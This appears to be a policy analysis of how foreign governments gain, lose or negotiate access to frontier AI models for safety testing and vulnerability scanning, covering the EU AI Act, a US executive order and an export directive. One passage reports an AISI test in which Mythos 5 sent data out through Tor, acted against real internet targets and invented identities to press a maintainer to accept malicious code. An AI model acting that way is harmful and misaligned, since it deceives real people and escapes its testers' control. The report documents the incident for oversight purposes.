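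Other countries benefit from fixes to widely used software, whoever finds the flaws. But nobody in Project Glasswing is likely to have searched the private code of another country's payment system. An agency would therefore do well to start scanning such code with an open-weight model now, since attackers can do the same, and to keep asking for early access to closed models.

Governments also cannot count on a continued supply of new open models. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones on price and performance, so a government that wants the strongest downloadable model is mostly limited to Chinese ones. According to the committee, some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most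 advanced models. A copy already in Delhi would keep working, but it would fall further behind the attackers' tools with every release India could not get.

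## Who can require, delay or stop a test?

A developer can refuse to let a foreign government test a closed model, or end a test midway, unless a law requires it to cooperate. The European Union has such a law and Britain does not. The developer's home government can stop a test even if everyone else has agreed to it. In 2026 the American government cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models for almost three weeks, and later asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

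### What a developer can refuse

AISI tests closed models only with their developers' consent. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain set up the institute in 2023 and that leading companies have voluntarily let it test their models before release. If a developer declines, AISI can buy access once the model goes on sale, but it would then start testing later and get only the filtered version. AISI may be unable to buy access to a restricted model such as Mythos at all.

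A developer can also agree to a test but make it less useful, for instance by supplying the model only a few days before release. An institute that publishes a harsh report may worry about losing access to the next model, even if nobody threatens to withhold it. This worry is probably the main weakness of voluntary testing, because an institute could soften its criticism without outsiders ever knowing.

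Developers do gain from cooperating, because they can cite an institute's tests as evidence for their safeguards, and a developer that wants this evidence can't refuse the tests too often. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) defended the safeguards of its Fable 5 model by citing thousands of hours of attempts to break them, some by AISI and the US government.

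Developers also set the terms for ordinary customers, which can conflict with a testing government's needs. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If a cyber agency scanned payment code with Fable 5, its prompts would stay on Anthropic's machines for those 30 days unless the agency negotiated an exemption.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

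After supplying a model, a developer still influences what a customer can do with it. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, have fought in court over whether this influence makes the company a security risk.

The Department of War began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them. On 3 March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Challenges under these laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, and the courts reached opposite results.

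In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the government's record as "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from CCIA, an association of technology companies, explains that Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one claim and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

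The appeals case depended on the meaning of a 2018 law that Congress passed to protect government supply chains. The law defines a supply chain risk in terms of acts that "sabotage" a system, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that the law should require ill intent because Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority disagreed and focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it, neither of which requires a bad motive.

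According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the judges had more than one example of Claude not doing a task for government users because of restrictions Anthropic had built into it. They also had the example of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas.

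Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA agrees, though its members have an interest in keeping control of what they sell. The objection looks strong because restrictions on use are common in software licences. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

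The department's practical worry is reasonable, whatever the right reading of the law, and Australian officials had the same worry about depending on American suppliers. In May the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might cut off service at any time because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The administration was then trying to work out how to adopt Mythos. Less than a month later, the administration itself cut off Anthropic's customers.

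The ruling applies only to American procurement, so it gives foreign governments no rights. But the dispute suggests that in-country hosting would not give an agency full control over how it uses a model. If an agency had Claude on an air-gapped machine, Anthropic could not shut it off or update it against the agency's wishes, but the refusals trained into the weights would remain and the contract would still apply. The agency should therefore test the tasks it needs before signing, and have the contract list them. Anthropic would probably accept a list of defensive security tasks more readily than the Pentagon's demands, which concerned weapons and surveillance.

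### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, cooperation with a test can be a legal duty. The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The process has up to five steps:

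1. **Dialogue.** The office may start with a structured conversation in which the developer explains its internal tests and safeguards.
2. **Request for information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It has to state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.
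3. **Decision to evaluate.** If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning harm on a very large scale, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
4. **Access.** The Commission requests access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, which can include the source code. It may appoint independent experts to do the work.
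5. **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these duties, including by fines, followed on 2 August 2026. By early December 2026 the powers had been in force for only four months, too little time for a disputed fine to have gone through the courts. It is unclear whether the office has made a formal request under either article, and it could make one without announcing it.

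RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with American practice, in which a secret threshold determines which models the government sees first. A developer can read in the Act what the Commission may request, and can challenge a request that goes too far. But the EU's rules are vague about how much access is enough. The code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and Article 92 leaves unclear whether an evaluator may examine the weights.

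The articles also don't provide for in-country testing. If the Commission's experts use the developer's interface, the model stays on the developer's machines and the experts send their questions there. A central bank can't use Article 92 to scan its own payment code, because the article is for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks. A developer that keeps a model off the EU market can probably avoid the Act altogether for that model. This is a serious gap, because governments often most want to examine the models that developers restrict most tightly.

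Enforcement is harder when the developer is abroad. A foreign developer normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, who can receive the Commission's letters but usually doesn't have the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission could collect a fine from the company's European assets, but American courts have traditionally declined to enforce other governments' penalties.

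The stronger sanction is exclusion from the European market. This would be expensive for the developer, but European customers would also lose the model, possibly including a cyber agency that relied on it for scanning. The Commission would probably hesitate to impose it over a dispute about access.

A developer's home government can also forbid access that a foreign regulator requires. Suppose the European Commission requests access to an American model, and the US government then forbids the developer to let any foreigner use it. The developer would have to break either European or American law, and most of its staff, offices and model weights are in the United States. The Commission could try appointing American experts to run the evaluation there, but the US government might object to their sending the results to the Commission.

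### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would fall below it.

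The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. The developer can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The government has to protect the developer's intellectual property and guard against dishonest insiders while it has the model.

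The 30 days were a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, notes that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

The order does not mention foreign governments. An ally could perhaps become a trusted partner, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that nobody has published criteria for that status, and it wants NIST to write some. In October, when the framework was still secret, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was not known whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. An American company that wanted to help AISI might therefore not have known whether it was allowed to.

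The order gives the American government no general power to require a test, so on paper a developer can ignore the process. It rules out any mandatory licence or clearance before release, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

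Developers had less freedom in practice. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Think tanks that seldom agree have drawn the same conclusion from such episodes. The conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

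Developers have reasons besides fear to cooperate with Washington. The law firm Morrison Foerster tells developers, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, that early engagement may let them influence who the trusted partners are. RUSI adds that trusted-partner status may itself be commercially valuable. A foreign government can rarely offer an American company as much, so a developer that has to choose will usually choose Washington.

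### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration showed that it could go well beyond a voluntary framework. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, with an export control directive. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

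American rules have long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The directive thus depended on who was using the model, not on where it ran. It would have barred an Indian official whether the server was in Mumbai or Virginia, and also an Indian engineer at a bank in New York.

Anthropic cut off everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. To block only foreigners, it would have needed to know the citizenship of every user, including the employees of companies that had built Claude into their own products. An email address and a payment card don't reveal that. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they now need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, a developer could obey a similar directive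 by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would then have less reason to complain, and the government might find a ban easier to impose.

Anthropic disputed the reason for the directive. According to the company, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described only a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge.

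The company wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It also reported that none of the testers, who included AISI and the American government, had found a universal jailbreak (one that works very broadly) before the launch. Good results in official tests therefore evidently don't guarantee that a foreign agency can keep using a model.

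Access returned around the beginning of July, after a suspension of almost three weeks, but on unequal terms. By early August, AISI had run dozens of tests on Mythos 5, while Indian agencies still had no access to it. The payment agency in Delhi regained Fable 5 but still lacked Mythos 5, the model it most wanted.

RUSI concludes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". A developer that turned down a White House request in September would have had reason to think an order could follow, given the letter it got in June.

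### Britain loses its place and gets it back

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to AISI. This was a first for an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Only American organisations could use the model, but Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give international partners access as quickly as possible.

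AISI still tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week, though OpenAI rated the model as having "critical" cyber capability. Apparently, either Washington was not yet blocking every powerful model, or it had finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its partners, including Anthropic. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

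On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. That may be unfair to Anthropic if it was following a US government request both times. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1.

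An American official told Politico that going first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with the testing of Fable 5, which AISI and the US government both tested in the weeks before its June launch. The Americans may always have started earlier, or the official may have been describing a newer rule as an old one.

On 11 October, less than three weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, so developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing Washington. The Straits Times described this as a softer stance towards international safety work, two days after Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain but expected a fight, because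 the British government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation.

The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that AISI would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Public reports do not make clear how much access it has had since. The reversal was also not a published rule that a developer or a British official could hold Washington to.

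AISI and Anthropic continued to cooperate in another form. On 23 October AISI published a report on an accident in its own tests, and Anthropic published a parallel assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI's security staff had noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. They reviewed 122 runs of one cyber challenge and found 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In one run, Mythos 5 invented identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code.

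The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. But AISI had deliberately left the models connected to the internet with the developers' cyber filters off, and it admitted that these choices partly enabled the behaviour. Before handing over a model without safeguards, a developer could reasonably ask any foreign tester to show that its practice networks are sealed. The accident would be a poor reason to stop testing, since it revealed something important about how Mythos 5 behaves.

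### Testing first or testing together

The American government says it goes first because it wants its own systems to be secure before developers share a model with partners. This is a serious reason, because a model that is very good at finding flaws can find them in American government networks, as Mythos did, and the agencies need time to find and fix them. Each additional tester also adds a place from which the model's answers, or an attack by the model, might escape.

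The argument is much stronger for scanning than for evaluation. An institute such as AISI measures a model on practice networks and does not need to hold the weights, so letting it start in the same week would add little danger to American systems. An allied cyber agency that could use the model to scan real software would pose a greater risk, because it might find a flaw in a program that the US government also uses and not disclose it. The order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning and distribute fixes, but gives foreign governments no role in it.

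Allies have their own security reasons for wanting access to a model before its release. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and once a model is public, attackers can use it to attack either country. If the US government finds a software flaw first and shares the fix, Britain benefits from the delay. If it keeps the flaw secret for its own spies to use, Britain is worse off than if AISI's colleagues in British intelligence had been able to examine the model at the same time.

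Waiting also uses up time that a second tester needs. Suppose a developer gives a model to the American government 45 days before the public release, and the government keeps it to itself for the full 30 days. AISI would then have 15 days. That is about 11 working days, roughly half of the 20 working days that the European code of practice describes as appropriate. If AISI also started on the first day, it would have about 32 working days.

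Two teams that work separately can check each other. AISI might catch a mistake in the classified American process, which no outside expert reviews. Agreement would be stronger evidence if neither team had seen the other's results first, and disagreement would often show that one team had set the model up badly.

Australia, Japan, Canada and India could all make the same case as Britain, and a developer cannot support a dozen teams in the busiest weeks before a release. Allied governments could let one or two institutes test on behalf of the rest and share the findings. This would suit general questions about a model's abilities, but a country would want to search its own payment code itself.

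A short head start with a fixed end would address most of the American concern. Washington could, for example, have exclusive access to a new model for a week to look for urgent flaws in its own systems. Allied evaluators would then begin while American tests continued. Developers could plan for this rule if Washington published it, whereas a private request can change from one model to the next.

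Britain could also pass a law requiring developers to give AISI access. Access would then no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but it would still depend on Washington's. Anthropic appears to have followed the White House's request in September even though it was not legally binding, and the company would be in a worse position if British law required what an American directive prohibited.

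## What have India and other governments obtained so far?

By November 2026, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had access to Mythos, and Indian customers could run Anthropic's public Claude models inside the country. Officials asked in May for Mythos to run in India too, but there is no public evidence that it has. The cybersecurity agencies of the EU and South Korea also obtained access to Mythos, but it isn't publicly known where they use it.

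### India's requests in April and May

In April, Anthropic gave an early version of the model, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, described the group as entirely American and pointed out that India lacked access even though it hosts more than 2,100 technical and back-office centres, many of them for companies in the group. By the end of the month, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman confirmed that the IT ministry was talking to the US administration, Anthropic and organisations already testing the model, according to cioNetworks' *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026).

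Officials from the finance and IT ministries and CERT-In then met Anthropic's India team online. Business Today quotes an official calling the meetings exploratory. The government first wanted to know whether Mythos was a real technological leap or people were exaggerating.

By early May the government was also asking Anthropic to host its Claude models in India. Officials argued that banks, telecom companies and critical infrastructure could not rely on AI hosted abroad, because of foreign jurisdiction, compliance rules and national security. Anthropic gave no assurance, according to Outlook Business. Both articles draw on the same report by Moneycontrol, an Indian news site, so they aren't independent sources.

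Later in May, Bloomberg Government described a more specific request from India, which wanted Mythos in a secure setup, preferably inside the country. India had already picked a facility for tests with sensitive data and shortlisted sectors and experts. Its foreign ministry led the talks with American officials, since Anthropic had told India that the US government would decide who got the model. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said Washington was "definitely looking at" some of India's requests, but gave no details.

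Meanwhile, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) tested their software with Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sells to the public, rather than with Mythos. Infosys runs India's service-tax system and TCS its passport system, so a great deal depends on their software, and any flaw that Opus 4.7 finds is worth fixing. But if it finds nothing, the companies still know little about what Mythos would find. CERT-In was testing the Aadhaar national identity system and government login systems, though it is unclear with which model.

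### The first Indian organisations, and the June suspension

On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join Glasswing. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic named neither the countries nor the organisations. According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, the list of countries in the press, which included India, Japan and South Korea, came from one unnamed person who spoke to the Financial Times.

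Indian officials confirmed the next day that fewer than ten Indian organisations had received access to Mythos. They came from both government and the private sector, according to Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*. An even split of 150 organisations among 15 countries would have given each country ten, so India was not obviously snubbed.

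The large IT services companies were not in the group, although their industry body, Nasscom, had asked Anthropic to include Indian technology firms. The government had declined to represent private companies and had asked specifically for access for CERT-In. Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) reports that the government would receive a preview of Mythos through selected public bodies, which could include CERT-In. An official expected Anthropic to name the participants within days, but Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that neither the company nor the participants had done so by 8 June.

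Anthropic's stated criteria don't explain the choice of partners very well. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Banks around the world use Infosys's Finacle software, which would probably meet that threshold. Security requirements or American preferences may have counted against the Indian firms, but neither Anthropic nor Washington has explained the selection.

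Ten days after the expansion, the American export directive made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the Economic Times podcast *Mythos Blocked*, Chowdhury (2026) said India was "suddenly cut off" just after gaining access. This may be an overstatement, because the directive did not affect Anthropic's other models, according to the company's statement in The Wire, and the programme that organisations joined in June was built around Mythos Preview.

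Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept Mythos Preview. Both companies are American, so their experience doesn't show what happened in India. A handful of Indian organisations had the preview in August, but they may have kept it throughout or lost it for some weeks and got it back.

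### CERT-In's sandbox and the 60 to 70 per cent estimate

*India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that Fable 5 returned to India on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed with the original Glasswing participants. India kept negotiating. IT secretary S. Krishnan said CERT-In had meanwhile set up a controlled sandbox, or "war room", where its staff used other AI models to find and fix software flaws. He called this a "dry run" for Mythos, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*. He did not publicly identify the models or say where they ran.

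Practising with weaker models makes sense, because finding flaws is only part of the work. Krishnan noted that many of the weaknesses Mythos uncovered had remained because people considered them low priority or too expensive to fix. Anthropic thinks the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching flaws. CERT-In could rehearse those steps without Mythos. Krishnan was also encouraging government departments to set aside at least 15 per cent of their IT budgets for cybersecurity.

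Officials rated the substitutes at 60 to 70 per cent, but sources differ on what this was a percentage of. Gupta quotes Krishnan as telling an industry summit that the other models were "currently around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), an IANS report on the same speech, says that existing models could do 60 to 70 per cent of the testing exercise. Ten days later, IANS gave the figure as a share of Mythos's capabilities. The direct quotation makes the comparison with Mythos's capabilities more likely, but the government has not published a method for either version.

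Suppose Mythos would find 1,000 flaws in the government's code, spread evenly over its systems. If "65 per cent as capable" means finding 65 per cent of the flaws, the substitutes would miss 350. If it means that CERT-In can do 65 per cent of the planned testing, the agency could now test the code that contains 650 of the flaws, but might still miss many of them. If both were true, it would find about 42 per cent of the total (0.65 × 0.65).

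"Capable" could also refer to a benchmark score, in which case the percentage depends heavily on the benchmark. By Z.ai's own figures, its later model GLM-5.3 scored about 70 per cent as high as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, but slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym. Whatever the officials measured, the flaws that weaker models miss are probably the hardest to find. An attacker with a model like Mythos would be almost alone in being able to find them, so the remaining 30 to 40 per cent could account for a much larger share of the danger.

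### Local Claude in August, Mythos in November

The local inference that Anthropic announced in August met part of India's request from May, but it didn't include Mythos. It is unclear whether the request influenced the launch. Shinde links the launch to growing demand from Indian organisations, and Anthropic had good commercial reasons to serve banks and public agencies that must process data locally. CERT-In could have used the service for its sandbox, but there is no report that it did.

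On 3 November, sources in India's IT ministry said that CERT-In had gained access to Mythos, almost seven months after Anthropic announced the model. They promised a slow start because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to a report by the news agency PTI in Free Press Journal.

PTI did not report where the model runs. The newspaper's summary above the article mentions limited datasets in an "isolated environment", but nothing in PTI's text supports this. Even if the phrase is accurate, CERT-In could be sending selected prompts from isolated computers to a server in the United States. CERT-In's caution is not evidence of local hosting either. It would have good reason to choose each piece of code carefully if it were sending code abroad, or if it were still unsure what a model on its own premises might do.

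Several other terms of the arrangement are unknown:

- whether CERT-In has Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or the newer Mythos 5.1
- whether Anthropic relaxed any safeguards, and how long it keeps the agency's prompts
- whether CERT-In may scan code that belongs to others, such as banks or the payments corporation
- what the US government approved, and whether it or Anthropic can end the access without notice

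The version CERT-In received matters especially because the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Mythos 5 at cyberattacks, became public the same month. If it was Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, CERT-In had little or no head start over attackers.

The table sets India's requests against what it is known to have received.

| Request | First reported | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Take part in Project Glasswing | April | Fewer than ten organisations admitted in June |
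| Mythos for CERT-In | June | Access confirmed in November, version and location undisclosed |
| Claude models hosted in India | May | Public models available through AWS in India since August |
| Mythos in a secure setup, preferably in India | May | No public evidence that India has it |
| Glasswing places for Indian technology firms (Nasscom's request) | May | Large IT services companies left out in June |

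### The European Union

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 about eight weeks before the news about CERT-In. Anthropic had promised it access in June, but the American directive delayed this. On 10 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had the model and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Selected partners had first received it three months earlier (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

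ENISA was testing how Mythos 5 detects vulnerabilities, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The agency may have been evaluating the model's skill, using it to scan European software, or both. It still had no access to Mythos 5.1. Regnier did not say where Mythos 5 ran.

The Commission's new powers under the AI Act had come into force about five weeks earlier, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Those powers belong to the Commission and its AI Office, not to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. So this looks like a negotiated favour to ENISA, although Anthropic may have been more generous because it expected to deal with the Commission as a regulator.

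### South Korea and Japan

In April South Korea, like India, was outside Glasswing. Lee Haemin, a member of its National Assembly, objected that Britain had access through AISI while Korea had none. Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung replied that the government was asking to join, according to Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*. While the government waited, the science ministry planned to share flaws found in simulated attacks using Claude Opus 4.7, the model that Infosys and TCS were using. DigitalToday's *South Korea's ICT ministry eyes access to Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the ministry also wanted a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic.

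On 3 June the ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which responds to cyber incidents, had joined Glasswing. Reuters reported that Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom had joined too. Korea also had a second supplier, because in May the ministry had joined OpenAI's programme for giving governments trusted access to its cyber models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government*.

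The Korean organisations had their login credentials for Mythos but had not begun using it actively when the American directive arrived, according to Herald Corp. SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* also reports that the restrictions came before any practical use. Anthropic had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*, so its partners could hardly have had much warning. As in India, it is unclear whether the Koreans lost Mythos Preview or only the newer Mythos 5. It is also unclear when KISA first ran either model.

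The evidence on Japan is much thinner. The Financial Times lists Japan among the countries with new Glasswing members, but the reports do not name any Japanese government body. Amari (2026), in *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense*, reports that Japanese banks are working with Google and Anthropic to use frontier models for cyberdefense. This private use does not establish that the government obtained Mythos. The Japanese institute did not need similar access to evaluate GLM-5.3, because that model's weights are public.

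| | Who got access | Model | Activity | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Fewer than ten unnamed organisations; later CERT-In | Mythos Preview; version unknown for CERT-In | Scanning, with some evaluation first at CERT-In | Not disclosed |
| India | Customers of AWS | Public Claude models | General use, including by banks | India |
| EU | ENISA | Mythos 5; OpenAI models including GPT-6 Astra | Testing of vulnerability detection | Not disclosed |
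| South Korea | KISA; reportedly Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom | Mythos, through Glasswing | Scanning planned; no active use before 12 June | Not disclosed |
| Japan | Banks; reportedly other unnamed organisations | Models from Google and Anthropic; Mythos reported | Cyberdefence | Not disclosed |

The only local hosting documented in the table is for models that Anthropic sells to everybody. The Singaporean state bodies that adopted Gemini on their own premises also got a commercial product. So far, governments have publicly obtained either closed models hosted in their own countries or some of the most restricted models, but no foreign government is known to have obtained one of the most restricted models hosted in its own country.

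### What gave governments bargaining power

Being a large customer seems to help a country obtain what a developer can grant by itself. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and its annualized spending on Claude had doubled since October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. That gives Anthropic good reason to offer local inference. But India's spending didn't secure confirmed access to Mythos for CERT-In before November, and it didn't protect Indian customers from the June directive.

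Investment didn't protect the Koreans either. Samsung and SK Hynix had invested around a trillion won in Anthropic as "strategic infrastructure partners", according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Korea JoongAng Daily considers their place in Glasswing a natural extension of that relationship. This is plausible for the companies but explains less about KISA, because Indian organisations joined in the same expansion and the reports mention no comparable investment by them.

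The US government had the most influence over the restricted models. Anthropic told India this in May, and the June directive confirmed it by interrupting European and Korean plans at the same time. A government that wants one of these models therefore needs something to offer the US, and its country's commercial value to the developer may matter little.

India has some bargaining power because it could rely more on Chinese models. An Indian official told Bloomberg that closer cooperation with the US would reduce India's reliance on China. Indian companies are already considering Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Gupta reports that companies that switch would be slow to return, since they would have to repeat performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. Washington and Anthropic both have reason to prevent such a switch. But using this as leverage could backfire,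 as Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the Indian firm AI&Beyond, warned that the US might take widespread use of Chinese models as a geopolitical signal.

Indian commentators would prefer fixed rules to this kind of bargaining. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, wants India to ask for the same treatment as American allies, or at least for transparent criteria. The Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, has proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor" with the US, under which India would get models in return for meeting agreed security conditions. This is a proposal and not an agreement, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026). Fixed rules would make planning easier. Britain has kept its early access to new American models, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, but its AI minister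 had to confirm this after reports that the White House had restricted that access.

These cases are too few to rank the sources of bargaining power. India, the EU and South Korea differ in market size, investment, law and relations with Washington, and nearly all the evidence concerns one American developer in a single year. ENISA may have received Mythos 5 before CERT-In because of the EU's legal powers, because Anthropic had promised it access earlier, or because its security arrangements were ready sooner. Most of the dates are those of announcements, so CERT-In could have been using some version of Mythos before November.

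The known cases also probably overstate how often governments succeed. Ministries like to announce that they have obtained a famous model, but a government that asked and got nothing has little reason to say so. The announcements also prove only that somebody received access. KISA could not find any flaws while its credentials were unused, and neither ENISA nor CERT-In appears to have published anything it found with Mythos.
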